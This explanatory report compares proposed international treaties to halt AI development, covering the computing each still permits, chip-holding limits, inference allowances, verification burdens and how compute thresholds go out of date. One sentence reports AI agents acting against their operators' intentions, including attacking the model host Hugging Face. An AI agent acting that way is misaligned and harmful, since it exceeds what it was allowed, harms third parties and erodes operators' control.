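# How much computing an AI development halt still permits, and what it costs to verify

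## Why a halt on AI development leaves some computing permitted

A halt on AI development is a proposed international agreement to stop making general-purpose AI systems more capable. Its advocates fear that developers will otherwise build artificial superintelligence (AI far better than humans at every cognitive task) before anyone knows how to control it. Proposals commonly start with the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, and add other countries later.

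The detailed proposals ban large training runs rather than computing in general. The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation whose staff expect superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have states forbid the training of new models above a certain size. People could still use today's chatbots, keep a gaming computer at home, or develop software for medical diagnosis.

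An agreement of this kind is a near-total halt, which stops general capabilities from advancing but leaves some AI computing legal. The permitted-compute floor (or "the floor") is the level of training or chip ownership below which the agreement bans nothing. The limiting case is a complete shutdown, in which states switch off or destroy all but a trivial number of AI chips. MIRI researchers considered that option and decided against it.

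### Training, inference and the units of computing

A present-day AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. In training, a computer sets these numbers by working through data, repeatedly comparing the model's output with the desired one and adjusting the parameters slightly. Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a language model learns the general patterns of text. Post-training is any later training of the same model, for instance to make it follow instructions or write better code. Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question, without changing its parameters.

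Researchers measure the size of a training run by counting its floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. They measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). MIRI's paper uses the NVIDIA H100 as its reference chip and gives the size of any set of chips in "H100-equivalents". The H100 is a data-centre chip that performs 990 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision.

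Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took 3 × 10^24 FLOP. One H100 running at its rated speed of 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second would need about 96 years to do this. Ten thousand H100s would need three and a half days at that speed, or about a week at half that speed, which is closer to what real training runs achieve.

Running a trained model, called inference, takes far less hardware than training it. A developer may need 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, but Barnett notes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that the same model runs on a cluster of only a few. A government trying to control training can therefore concentrate on a limited number of large sites, but to control inference it would have to reach very small ones.

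### How a halt differs from a threshold regime

Under a threshold regime, AI development continues, and duties or bans apply only above a high level of training compute, such as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. A near-total halt sets the same kind of threshold much lower, at 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's draft. The lower threshold adds fewer models than one might expect, but the consequences of crossing it are much greater. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, from May 2026, estimates that there were about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP as of 2025, and Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 above 10^24 in the middle of that year. Under a threshold regime, a developer might have to file a report or run a safety test and could then continue. Had the halt been in force, training any of those 50 to 100 models would have been illegal, as would training a larger successor now.

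A compute limit alone would not stop capabilities from improving, however low it was. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that even under a limit set below what developers commonly use, better training data and algorithms would keep improving models. MIRI's draft therefore pairs the limit with a ban on research into stronger methods for training general-purpose systems. Permitting small training runs depends on this ban, because they are harmless only as long as nobody finds out how to do much more with the same amount of computing.

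### The four permissions

The halt leaves four things permitted: training runs below a FLOP limit, chip holdings below a size limit, exempted narrow systems, and inference on existing models. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft for a worldwide moratorium above a set amount of computing, gave an early reason for permitting some computing, which was the chance to spread the benefits of safe systems while the most powerful ones are on hold. Later papers added reasons more closely related to enforcement.

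Small training runs stay lawful partly because they look harmless and partly because nobody could reliably stop them. Under MIRI's draft, a run below 10^22 FLOP needs no approval. Scher and colleagues report that models of that size have so far appeared innocuous, though progress in methods could change this. Sixteen H100s take about a week to reach that amount, so a hobbyist would not break the law by accident. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, published in Mint, favours a global pause on frontier training but concedes that one evader with one computer may be impossible to detect. A ban on small runs would therefore bind only the people willing to obey it, unless governments watched private computers.

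The limit on chip holdings reflects the same worry about private computers. MIRI's draft leaves sets of up to 16 H100-equivalents unsupervised, hardware that cost around $500,000 in 2025. MIRI likens this to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. A single H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so hardly any household comes close to the limit. The drafters also see no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips, so they count total speed instead of sorting chips by purpose. The treaty therefore doesn't restrict ordinary computing below the limit, though a military data centre above it might face some form of inspection even if it does no AI work.

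Small groups of chips are also hard to detect. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the treaty, Scher (2025) points out that one H100 draws about as much power as an average home. A data centre with 50,000 of them uses as much electricity as a town, but sixteen use only as much as a short street, which no utility company would notice. Scher and colleagues consider facilities with 100,000 chips easy to find and expect difficulty somewhere below 100, which is partly why they did not set their limit lower. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they would find it morally undesirable even if it worked. In an earlier MIRI paper, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) also hoped to exempt home computers, but said the exemption may have to end if advanced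 models have already spread widely or if dangerous work comes to need very little computing.

Whether a narrow system is permitted depends on what it does rather than how much computing went into it. MIRI's draft lets the treaty's technical body approve exemptions for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations, in some cases above the general ban threshold and under supervision. Research on drug discovery, materials science or climate modelling remains allowed as long as it does not advance general abilities. The danger that motivates the halt comes from general abilities, so a driving system adds little danger and may bring large benefits. Finke observes that broad restrictions forgo such benefits, which is why most proposals envision an end to the agreement. Exemptions allow some of these benefits before then. The group writing in Mint also suggests internationally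 governed "scientific preserves" for chips that can train models.

Inference, or running existing models, is the most economically important use of computing that a halt can permit, and some plans are built around it. The first option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a temporary American pause that could require companies to use all their computing for inference. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, by William Fithian and Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, explains a plan that goes further, the "hardwired pause" proposed by the group behind the *Mint* article, to which both belong. For perhaps ten years, factories would make chips that can only run existing models instead of chips that can train frontier models. The world's total AI computing could even grow under this plan.

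The political reason for this permission, according to Barnett, is that people and firms that depend on AI will resist a halt less if they can keep what they already use. The permission also gives states an incentive to join. Under MIRI's draft, a country that accepts supervision may keep running its chips and buying new ones, while countries outside the agreement would in most cases be blocked from buying them.

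A ban on inference would also be hard to enforce on models already in circulation. Developers have released the weights of many large models for anyone to download, and no government can recall them. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Even an unreleased model exists in numerous copies, because ordinary training spreads it over many chips and saves it at intervals. Nobody has a method of proving to a rival state that every copy is gone. Scher and colleagues conclude that governments cannot keep people from using the released models but can prevent extensive retraining of them, which takes a lot of computing. Their draft therefore sets a separate, lower limit for post-training.

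All of this assumes that existing models are safe enough to run, which is the weakest part of the case. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that the models available that August did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence by much. Barnett held to the same position in August 2026, but warned that governments would have to monitor inference as well if a model could give substantial help in building dangerous successors. Such judgements go out of date quickly. Nautilus reports that industry insiders raised the alarm in the autumn of 2026 after AI agents had acted in ways their operators did not intend, including by attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents work by running inference, so incidents like this one bear directly on whether inference should stay permitted.

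### What a complete shutdown would give up

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause between two rival powers, illustrates what a complete shutdown would lose. In its scenario, a leading laboratory at full speed uses 50 percent of its computing for research into stronger models, 45 percent for customers and 5 percent for safety research. A near-total halt would end the first use, whereas a complete shutdown would also idle the half used for customers and safety research. The model assumes these shares and does not take them from any company's accounts.

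The 5 percent may matter more than its size suggests. In Gan's calibration, a year of safety research at that level reduces the monthly risk of catastrophe from later models to 36 percent of what it would have been. Half of the learning needs no dedicated computing, so researchers could continue with every chip off, but by the same formula the risk would then fall only to about 60 percent. The exact values should be treated with caution, but their direction counts against a complete shutdown, which would slow the research that a halt is supposed to allow time for.

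The sums of money at stake are also much larger than in past agreements on harmful technologies. In August 2025 Scher compared the chip maker Nvidia, then worth about $4 trillion on the stock market, with the market for ozone-depleting CFCs at the time of the Montreal Protocol, which was on the order of $10 billion. The 400-fold ratio means little because it compares a company's share value with the size of a product market, but AI is clearly the much larger industry. In November 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called even a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", citing the benefits of AI among his reasons. Anthropic could keep selling its existing models under a pause that permits inference, but not under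 a complete shutdown.

Scrapping chips and the factories that make them would have one clear advantage. A country that later broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give other states time to respond. Scher and colleagues did not find that this clearly outweighed the losses.

### What inspectors would have to prove

Inspectors would have to search for hidden chips under either kind of agreement, but their work at the data centres that states have declared would differ. After a complete shutdown, they need only confirm that the chips there have no power or have been removed. If an agreement permits some uses, the chips run day and night, and inspectors need proof that operators are using them as claimed. Gan's three uses all run on the same hardware, and a rack that serves customers this week can train a model the next. Inspectors must therefore establish that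 declared chips do only permitted things, such as inference on existing models (*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, 2026).

MIRI's draft treaty permits a large data centre to run only as long as the treaty's technical body can check what happens inside. If that body finds that its methods cannot give sufficient assurance about a set of chips, the operator must power them off.

Each kind of permitted computing involves a different claim to check. The owner of a dozen chips claims that they are not part of a larger network. A laboratory with a modest training run claims that its total operations are below the limit. The maker of a diagnostic system claims that the model has no worrying general abilities. A company with a hundred thousand chips claims that it is using all of them to answer customers' questions.

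## Where published proposals draw the line

How hard these claims are to check depends on how much computing an agreement permits. The table below compares four texts that give figures. The most detailed is MIRI's agreement, which Scher and colleagues also published in conference proceedings in July 2026. They acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that shares MIRI's view of superintelligence. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a ban at the same level as MIRI's two years earlier. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025), an essay from the Future of Life Institute, sets its ban at a level a thousand times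 higher.

| Proposal | Training limit | Post-training limit | Chip-holding limit | Inference | Exemptions | Who may change the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | Ban above 10^24 FLOP, approval and supervision above 10^22 | Ban above 10^23 FLOP | Sets above 16 H100-equivalents only in declared, monitored sites | Existing models may run | Safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology, other work judged safe | Technical body, subject to a US and a Chinese veto |
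| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Same | Same | Same, measured by speed alone | Same | Same list, by two-thirds vote | Majority of a 15-state council |
| Miotti | Ban above 10^24 FLOP, regulation above 10^21 | None of its own | No number; states report "large concentrations" | Ban on using any system above 10^24 FLOP | None listed | Yearly conference, later an agency |
| Aguirre | Ban above 10^27 FLOP, registration above 10^25 | Counts towards the model's total | None; extra checks on clusters from 10^18 FLOP/s | Cap of 10^20 FLOP/s | Lighter liability for small, weak, narrow or passive systems | International agency, in discussion with member states |

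### The limits in chip time and money

Scher and colleagues convert their limits into chip time by assuming that H100s calculate at 8-bit precision and use half their capacity for useful work, which they call realistic but optimistic. Each chip then completes about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second. The next table applies the same assumptions to every limit and adds the thresholds in two existing laws, the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53. The cost column scales from MIRI's estimate that a run of 10^24 FLOP would cost around a million dollars.

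| FLOP | Where the line applies | On 16 H100s | On 100,000 H100s | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | Miotti: regulation begins | 0.7 days | 10 seconds | $1,000 |
| 10^22 | MIRI: supervision begins | 7.3 days | Under 2 minutes | $10,000 |
| 10^23 | MIRI: post-training ban | 73 days | 17 minutes | $100,000 |
| 10^24 | MIRI and Miotti: training ban | 730 days | 2.8 hours | $1 million |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act; Aguirre: registration | 7,300 days (20 years) | 1.2 days | $10 million |
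| 10^26 | California SB 53 | 73,000 days (200 years) | 12 days | $100 million |
| 10^27 | Aguirre: training ban | 730,000 days (2,000 years) | 117 days | $1 billion |

Training at 16-bit precision would roughly double these times. For the smaller runs, the figures in the 100,000-chip column are also lower bounds, because a small run cannot use that many chips efficiently.

Sixteen chips would take two years to reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's proposed ban and 20 years to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25. A government that cares only about runs above 10^25 FLOP can therefore ignore small holdings, but one that bans runs above 10^24 has to know who owns 16 chips and whether the owner is adding more.

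A data centre with 100,000 H100s that normally answers customers' questions could in theory complete a run banned under MIRI's limit in about three hours, and one banned under Aguirre's limit in almost four months. An inspector who visited once a week would have about 16 chances to notice the longer run but could easily miss the shorter one.

### Bans below the frontier

MIRI's agreement bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and supervision for those between 10^22 and 10^24. MIRI deliberately set the ban below the level of 2025's near-frontier models, such as the open-weight gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, because nobody knows how much computing a dangerous system would take. The agreement presumes that any unauthorised development beyond its limits aims at superintelligence, so a company that used 2 × 10^24 FLOP could not defend itself by showing that it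 only meant to build a better translation tool.

The agreement defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters. This includes fine-tuning (further training on narrower data), reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and large searches over training settings that update parameters along the way. Developers must count the operations in the number format they used or the equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. Without that rule, a developer could halve its declared total by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers.

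The agreement bans post-training above 10^23 FLOP, and any further training of a model made before the agreement counts as post-training. For gpt-oss-120B, this limit equals 2 percent of the compute used in the original training run.

These limits apply to each run, and neither the definitions nor the article on training has a rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. Under a literal reading, the owner of 16 H100s could train one model for a week at a time, stop each run just short of 10^22 FLOP, and put about 5 × 10^23 FLOP into it over a year without asking permission. That is five times the post-training limit. An inspector would presumably treat the series as a single run, but the owner could dispute that under the current wording, so a final treaty would need an explicit rule.

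The head of the treaty's technical body can change the limits immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council initially has two members, the United States and China, and each holds a veto, so either could block a lasting change.

The draft on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has the same three FLOP limits and 16-chip limit, but it measures chips only by speed, while the newer, amended agreement also counts their memory. The main difference is who controls the limits. The draft proposes an International Superintelligence Agency under a council of 15 states, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. A majority of the members voting could change the limits, so six states would be enough at the minimum quorum of ten. A supervised run would count as approved if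 the agency did not respond within 30 days, whereas the amended agreement requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors.

MIRI thus kept its numerical limits and gave control over them to the two countries whose compliance matters most. That should make the agreement easier for them to sign. It also makes the limits harder to tighten later, because both countries must now consent, and both have large AI industries that would lose from tighter limits.

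The book drew a lower line for chips. A footnote to the website's draft describes the 16-chip limit as twice the level the book calls clearly safe, so the book's figure is eight. The footnote adds that 16 will likely stay safe for some time. Scher and colleagues also mention that the technical body might have to lower the limit to eight H100-equivalents. Eight chips would take about two weeks to reach the supervision line and four years to reach the ban.

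Miotti's treaty bans training above the same 10^24 FLOP and is stricter in most other respects. Its lower threshold is 10^21 FLOP, which 16 H100s pass in less than a day. Above that threshold, developers must show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits, information security rules and risk assessments.

Besides training, states would have to prohibit the deployment, transfer, possession and use of systems above the line, for both civilian and military purposes, with no exception for existing models. OpenAI would have had to switch off GPT-4, released in March 2023, which took roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train by outside estimates. By mid-2025 the ban would have applied to every model that MIRI counted above 10^24 FLOP, including open-weight models that no government can recall.

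Scher and colleagues defend a limit below the current maximum by pointing to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. The comparison fits Miotti's treaty better than their own MIRI agreement, because a naval version of the MIRI agreement would let countries keep their existing ships and only stop them from building bigger ones.

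Miotti's treaty also bans human-level AI, however little computing is used to build it. This would help if better methods allowed such a system to be built within the FLOP limit, but only if somebody could recognise it, and the treaty leaves how to do that to later negotiations.

Two of the treaty's terms would need more work before anyone could enforce them. Miotti defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, but developers mostly train large models with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, and he gives no rule for converting between them. If two 16-bit operations count as one 32-bit operation, the ban begins at 2 × 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's units. States must also report large concentrations of advanced hardware, but the treaty does not define "large". A conference in Geneva would review the limits at least once a year until a new international agency took over. Miotti expected the limits to fall as methods improved.

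### A cap above the frontier

Aguirre would ban training above 10^27 FLOP and inference above 10^20 FLOP/s. The largest known training runs of 2025 used roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about half his training cap. Scher and colleagues cite growth of four to five times a year in the training compute of frontier models. At that pace, the leading companies would have reached the cap in about six months.

Aguirre's cap is somewhat tighter than it looks because he counts all the computation that could have affected a model's output, going back to the point where a human significantly changed the inputs. The total includes data preparation, fine-tuning and the training of any other model that supplied data.

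The two counting rules give very different totals for distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a large one. Suppose the large model took 10^26 FLOP to train and the small one takes 10^23. Under Aguirre's rule, the small model's total is just over 10^26. Under MIRI's rule, it is 10^23, because producing the data does not change any parameters in the new model. Inspectors under MIRI's proposal would see the training data and could refuse the run, but the FLOP limit would not stop it.

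Aguirre's rule also makes a separate post-training limit unnecessary, since any further training adds to the model's total. The rule would not work with MIRI's lower threshold unless the drafters exempted existing models. A model that took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train is already over a limit of 10^24, so its owner could not lawfully fine-tune it even for an hour on a single chip.

None of the other three texts caps the rate of inference. Aguirre's figure of 10^20 FLOP/s is about what 100,000 H100s deliver at their rated 16-bit speed. He proposes the cap because he thinks preventing superintelligence requires limits on the scale at which a system runs as well as the scale of its training. The main essay of Keep the Future Human describes ways to build such limits into hardware. For instance, a licensing authority could permit a set amount of inference at a time and switch a model off by withholding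 the next licence. It could also limit a model's speed.

How much this would restrict ordinary services depends on how inspectors measure the rate. Aguirre defines it as the computation used for a system's next output, divided by the time between outputs. A chatbot that holds a million separate conversations may use very little computation for each. But he suggests approximating the rate by the total speed of the cluster running the model. By that measure, a popular chatbot on more than 100,000 H100s could break the limit even if each conversation used little computation. An agreement would have to choose between the two measures, and the choice would greatly affect the largest companies.

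Below the caps, development would continue under supervision. Companies would register training runs above 10^25 FLOP. Chips linked at high speed into a cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s, or about 1,000 H100s, would need regular permission from a remote controller to keep running.

A cluster just under Aguirre's threshold for extra checks, running at full rated speed, would take about 32 years to reach Aguirre's training ban. The largest cluster that MIRI leaves unmonitored would need only two years to reach MIRI's. MIRI's limit on chip holdings is about 60 times lower than Aguirre's threshold, but its training ban is a thousand times lower, so MIRI's proposal leaves a much smaller margin.

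Aguirre's plan would even permit systems that are at once highly autonomous, general and capable. Their developers would need advance approval from a national authority and, before deployment, a safety case, which is a documented argument that the risk stays within set bounds. Developers whose models stayed at or below a tenth of each cap could claim relief from strict liability, under which they would pay for harm without proof of fault. An international agency could lower the caps to compensate for better algorithms, or raise them once that was safe.

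The first step would be less formal than a treaty. The US government would ask companies to stop runs that might exceed the training cap, including foreign companies that do business in the United States or use American chips. It would urge other countries to do the same and could lift the pause if they refused.

### Limits that are not amounts of computing

Some proposals define a halt by what it should prevent and leave any FLOP limit for later. *AI Breakout Time* considers several options, including a freeze at the current frontier, a ban on dangerous capabilities, and limits on chip ownership or training run size. It rejects them all in favour of a limit expressed in time. Permitted AI would have to stay far enough from gravely dangerous capabilities that a skilled, well-funded team would need at least a certain amount of time to reach them.

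This rule has the advantage of being based on what a government wants from a halt, which is enough warning to respond. But an inspector cannot measure the distance to a system that nobody has built. To apply the rule in a data centre, negotiators would have to translate it into a number of chips or operations, which would require knowing how much computing the dangerous system takes. That amount is uncertain, which is also why FLOP limits are hard to set.

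More recently, Miotti has called for a ban on superintelligence itself. By June 2026 he headed ControlAI, an organisation that campaigns for such a ban, and *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) argued that countries need one to stay in control. Persuasion's *Time for a Global Moratorium on Superintelligence* proposes prohibiting superintelligence within the United States, adopting a policy of preventing it elsewhere, and working with other countries on an international agreement. The article argues that the industry's size makes monitoring possible, but warns that within a few years the necessary resources could become too small to monitor. Since this argument concerns computing, such a treaty would probably need a compute limit as well as a ban on superintelligence.

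*A Narrow Path* (2024) likewise begins with conditions for avoiding extinction and proposes policies to enforce them. Its early measures should lead to a stable system of international oversight. A later phase, called "Flourishing", would develop a science of measuring intelligence and methods for building AI that is safe by design.

The two inference-only plans of 2026, the AI Futures Project's American pause and the hardwired pause, restrict chips by the kind of work they do. Under the American pause, a company that moved a tenth of its chips from serving customers to a small training run would break the rule, even if the run stayed far below 10^24 FLOP.

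### The same numbers in existing law

Existing laws use compute thresholds at higher levels and for a different purpose, which is to trigger duties such as notification or published safety plans. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning. Aguirre sets his registration threshold at the EU's level and notes that a 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, required registration only above 10^26 FLOP.

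*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that regulators should use compute to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Evaluations and risk assessments would then inform the choice of safeguards. Mistakes are tolerable in such a filter, because the developer of a harmless model above the line only has to do some paperwork and testing. The paper also recommends that regulators update their thresholds as technology and markets change, and the European Commission can amend the EU's threshold.

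MIRI objects to relying on later tests because a model's capabilities become known only after training, when it may be too late to contain it. A ban on training has to apply before there is anything to test, so it needs a limit that developers can calculate in advance. That limit will also stop runs that would have been harmless.

MIRI's proposed ban starts at a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's, and its supervision starts at a thousandth of the EU's. When MIRI explained its thresholds online, a reader warned that officials might reject a ban so far below what current rules call "frontier", and suspected that legislators had chosen their figures for political feasibility rather than safety. MIRI replied that it had concentrated on the safety analysis and hoped this would also help regulators. The gap is smaller than it looks, since the laws' thresholds only mark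 which models deserve attention. Still, a government that now requires safety plans above 10^26 FLOP would have to explain to its companies why a run one hundredth that size should violate a treaty.

We can distinguish a halt from a cap by asking whether anyone could lawfully train a general-purpose model better than the best existing one. Under MIRI's agreement and the earlier draft, the FLOP limit and the research ban together prevent this, so both are near-total halts. Miotti's treaty is also a near-total halt for new models, and it also outlaws the best existing ones. It is not a complete shutdown, because smaller models and chips remain legal.

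Aguirre's plan fails the test because companies could train better models with approval until they reached 10^27 FLOP, which makes it a threshold regime with a ban above that level. The limit in *AI Breakout Time* could pass or fail, depending on how many months or years of warning governments demanded.

Of the four proposals, the two MIRI texts would demand the most of inspectors, because they set a very low limit on new training but allow old models to run at any scale. At a large site, inspectors would have to distinguish a few hours of illegal training from the inference around it. By contrast, Miotti's treaty would have removed the largest models from data centres, and Aguirre's would give inspectors months to notice a violation.

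## How the limits are chosen and how fast they go out of date

Drafters have to choose a compute limit before anyone can test the models it would rule out, and MIRI admits that nobody knows the right number. A limit that is too low would block much useful technology, while one that is too high may allow someone to build the system the agreement is meant to prevent.

### Why MIRI set the limit below the frontier

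Companies forecast the performance of large models with scaling laws, which relate the compute used in pre-training to the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen. MIRI gives two reasons why these laws cannot be used to predict the scale at which models become dangerous. First, a scaling law may predict how much a tenfold larger run will lower the loss, but not whether the resulting model could carry out AI research on its own. Predicting that would require linking loss to a benchmark, and the benchmark to real work, which is notoriously difficult. Second, scaling laws assume fixed methods and data, and both are improving quickly. MIRI thinks forecasts could become more reliable during a halt if research really stopped.

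Without a forecast, MIRI uses existing models as its guide, and it thought 2025 models might already be close to dangerous abilities. AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out that their models would substantially help novices make biological or chemical weapons, and OpenAI had announced plans for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where it is sensible to brake.

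The limit of 10^24 FLOP therefore includes a buffer. It is about a third of what DeepSeek-V3 took to train, a quarter of the total for its successor DeepSeek-R1, a fifth of the total for gpt-oss-120B, and one five-hundredth of the largest runs of 2025, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. MIRI wants to prevent superintelligence and other unacceptably dangerous systems, not every improvement on current models. But because it cannot tell how far beyond the frontier those systems are, it recommends staying below the frontier altogether.

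MIRI calls its two main compute limits gambles. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, betting that nobody could train a superintelligence with less compute than that and the methods and data available when the agreement starts. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would check that developers use only older, approved methods. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would not be supervised, on the bet that even methods developed secretly after the agreement starts would not make them dangerous.

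This reasoning supports a limit below the frontier, but not 10^24 specifically. A drafter who accepted every step could still choose 3 × 10^23 or 3 × 10^24, and MIRI says it is not tied to its figures. A higher limit would be easier to monitor, since a run on 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than one on 1,000, but MIRI gave this little weight.

### What a model near the limit can do

The buffer looks smaller when measured by ability than by compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, from September 2025, took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports that the model scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten widely used benchmarks. GPT-4 scored 21.5 on the same index with roughly five times as much training compute.

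Alibaba trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, released in the spring of 2025, with roughly 8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below the limit. It outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, which came out seven and a half months earlier and took about ten times as much compute. Under MIRI's agreement, a laboratory could train a model with as much compute as Qwen3-30B-A3B if it had approval.

Scher forecast that by September 29, 2026 somebody would match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp with around 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, with an 80 percent interval from 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24. Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who had criticised Scher's method, forecast a similar 3 × 10^23, with an interval from 6 × 10^22 to 10^24. The date has passed, but checking the forecasts requires reliable compute estimates for many small models, and Scher expected the index to change its mix of benchmarks.

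Sixteen H100s would need about 140 days to reach Scher's central estimate and 220 days to reach Shah's. If either estimate is roughly right, a group with no more hardware than MIRI would leave unsupervised could now reproduce a strong open model of late 2025 in well under a year. The group would break the agreement by passing 10^22 FLOP without approval, but inspectors would have no reason to visit based on its hardware alone.

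### Objections to the level

The reader who warned MIRI that regulators would balk at such a low limit also thought a strict halt might now be easier to argue for. The EU was simplifying its AI rules and an American executive order was undermining California's SB 53, which might suggest that lawmakers doubted their own thresholds. MIRI replied that it had concentrated on safety, which does not solve the political problem, but a higher limit would not solve it either. A government that does not believe in the danger has little reason to accept a ban at 10^25 FLOP, and one that does would care more about whether the ban works than about how far it departs from current law.

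Another reader thought the 16-chip allowance was needlessly strict and proposed 64. At half their rated 16-bit speed, 16 H100s would take almost 2,000 years to perform a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and runs of that size had not yet caused a catastrophe. Even if better methods cut the computing needed tenfold, 64 chips would take about 50 years. MIRI replied that the disagreement came mostly from the choice of target, because its own limit is 10^24 FLOP. On MIRI's assumption of faster 8-bit training, 64 chips would reach that limit in six months, and 16 would reach it in two years.

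The proposal for 64 chips also relies on a tenfold margin for better methods. At the rates of progress researchers have estimated, that margin could disappear in seven months to two years.

Another objection is that superintelligence might take far less computing than people assume. One reader thought 10^20 FLOP might be enough, which a single H100 can perform in little more than a day. Nobody could enforce a limit that low, so the reader wanted a plan that does not depend on enforcing one.

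MIRI's compute limits offer no protection in this case. Scher and colleagues concede that approaches other than deep learning, the training of large neural networks behind today's models, would probably need much less computing, and that the agreement would not hold up if one succeeded. They propose banning research that might discover such an approach. The objection is therefore mainly a challenge to the research ban, and gives no reason to prefer a higher compute limit, which would fail in the same way.

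### The arithmetic of decay

Even a well-chosen limit goes out of date. If better methods and data reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of r each year, the limit must fall by the same factor to hold the capability of the strongest permitted model constant. After t years, the threshold for MIRI's ban would have to be 10^24 / r^t FLOP.

The allowance for unmonitored chips must shrink at the same rate, because a group needs fewer chips each year to train an equally capable model in the same time. An allowance of 16 chips falls to 16 / r^t after t years and reaches a single chip after log 16 / log r years. At r = 3, the figure Scher and colleagues use, the allowance would be about five chips after one year, fewer than two after two years and one after about two and a half.

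The next table gives the results for several rates from the research literature. The last column shows when a run at today's ban limit would match one of the largest runs of 2025, which used 500 times as much compute.

| Yearly factor r | Required compute halves every | Ban limit after two years | 16 chips shrink to one after | 10^24 FLOP matches 5 × 10^26 FLOP of 2025 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
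| 3 | 7.6 months | 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 2.5 years | 5.7 years |
| 6 | 4.6 months | 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP | 1.5 years | 3.5 years |
| 10 | 3.6 months | 10^22 FLOP | 1.2 years | 2.7 years |
| 16 | 3 months | 3.9 × 10^21 FLOP | 1 year | 2.2 years |
| 60 | 2 months | 2.8 × 10^20 FLOP | 8 months | 1.5 years |

At a factor of ten, the threshold for the ban would have to fall within two years to the level where supervision now starts under MIRI's proposal. At a factor of 60, it would have to fall in the same period to an amount of computing that 16 H100s can perform in about five hours.

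Limits also go out of date before an agreement takes effect, which MIRI imagined happening one to two years after it chose the numbers. By then, a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve as much as a run three to nine times as large when MIRI chose the limit if r = 3, or 60 to 3,600 times as large if r = 60. MIRI expected some of this and gives it as one reason for starting with low limits.

A threshold regime goes out of date in the same way but has more room to adjust. Cutting a threshold of 10^26 FLOP a hundredfold would leave it at 10^24, which 16 chips would take two years to reach. The same cut to the ban in MIRI's agreement would lower it to 10^22, which those chips could reach in a week.

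Regulators in a threshold regime also have a reason to raise the threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the largest models is growing about fivefold a year, so a fixed threshold gradually covers more models, including many that are no longer near the frontier. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues recommend a mechanism for updating thresholds. Under a halt, the frontier doesn't advance, so this reason to raise the limits no longer offsets the need to lower them.

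Lowering the limits could be difficult, because any lasting change needs both American and Chinese consent. If the limits had to fall by a factor of 16 each year, the two countries would have to agree to halve them four times a year.

### How researchers measure the rate

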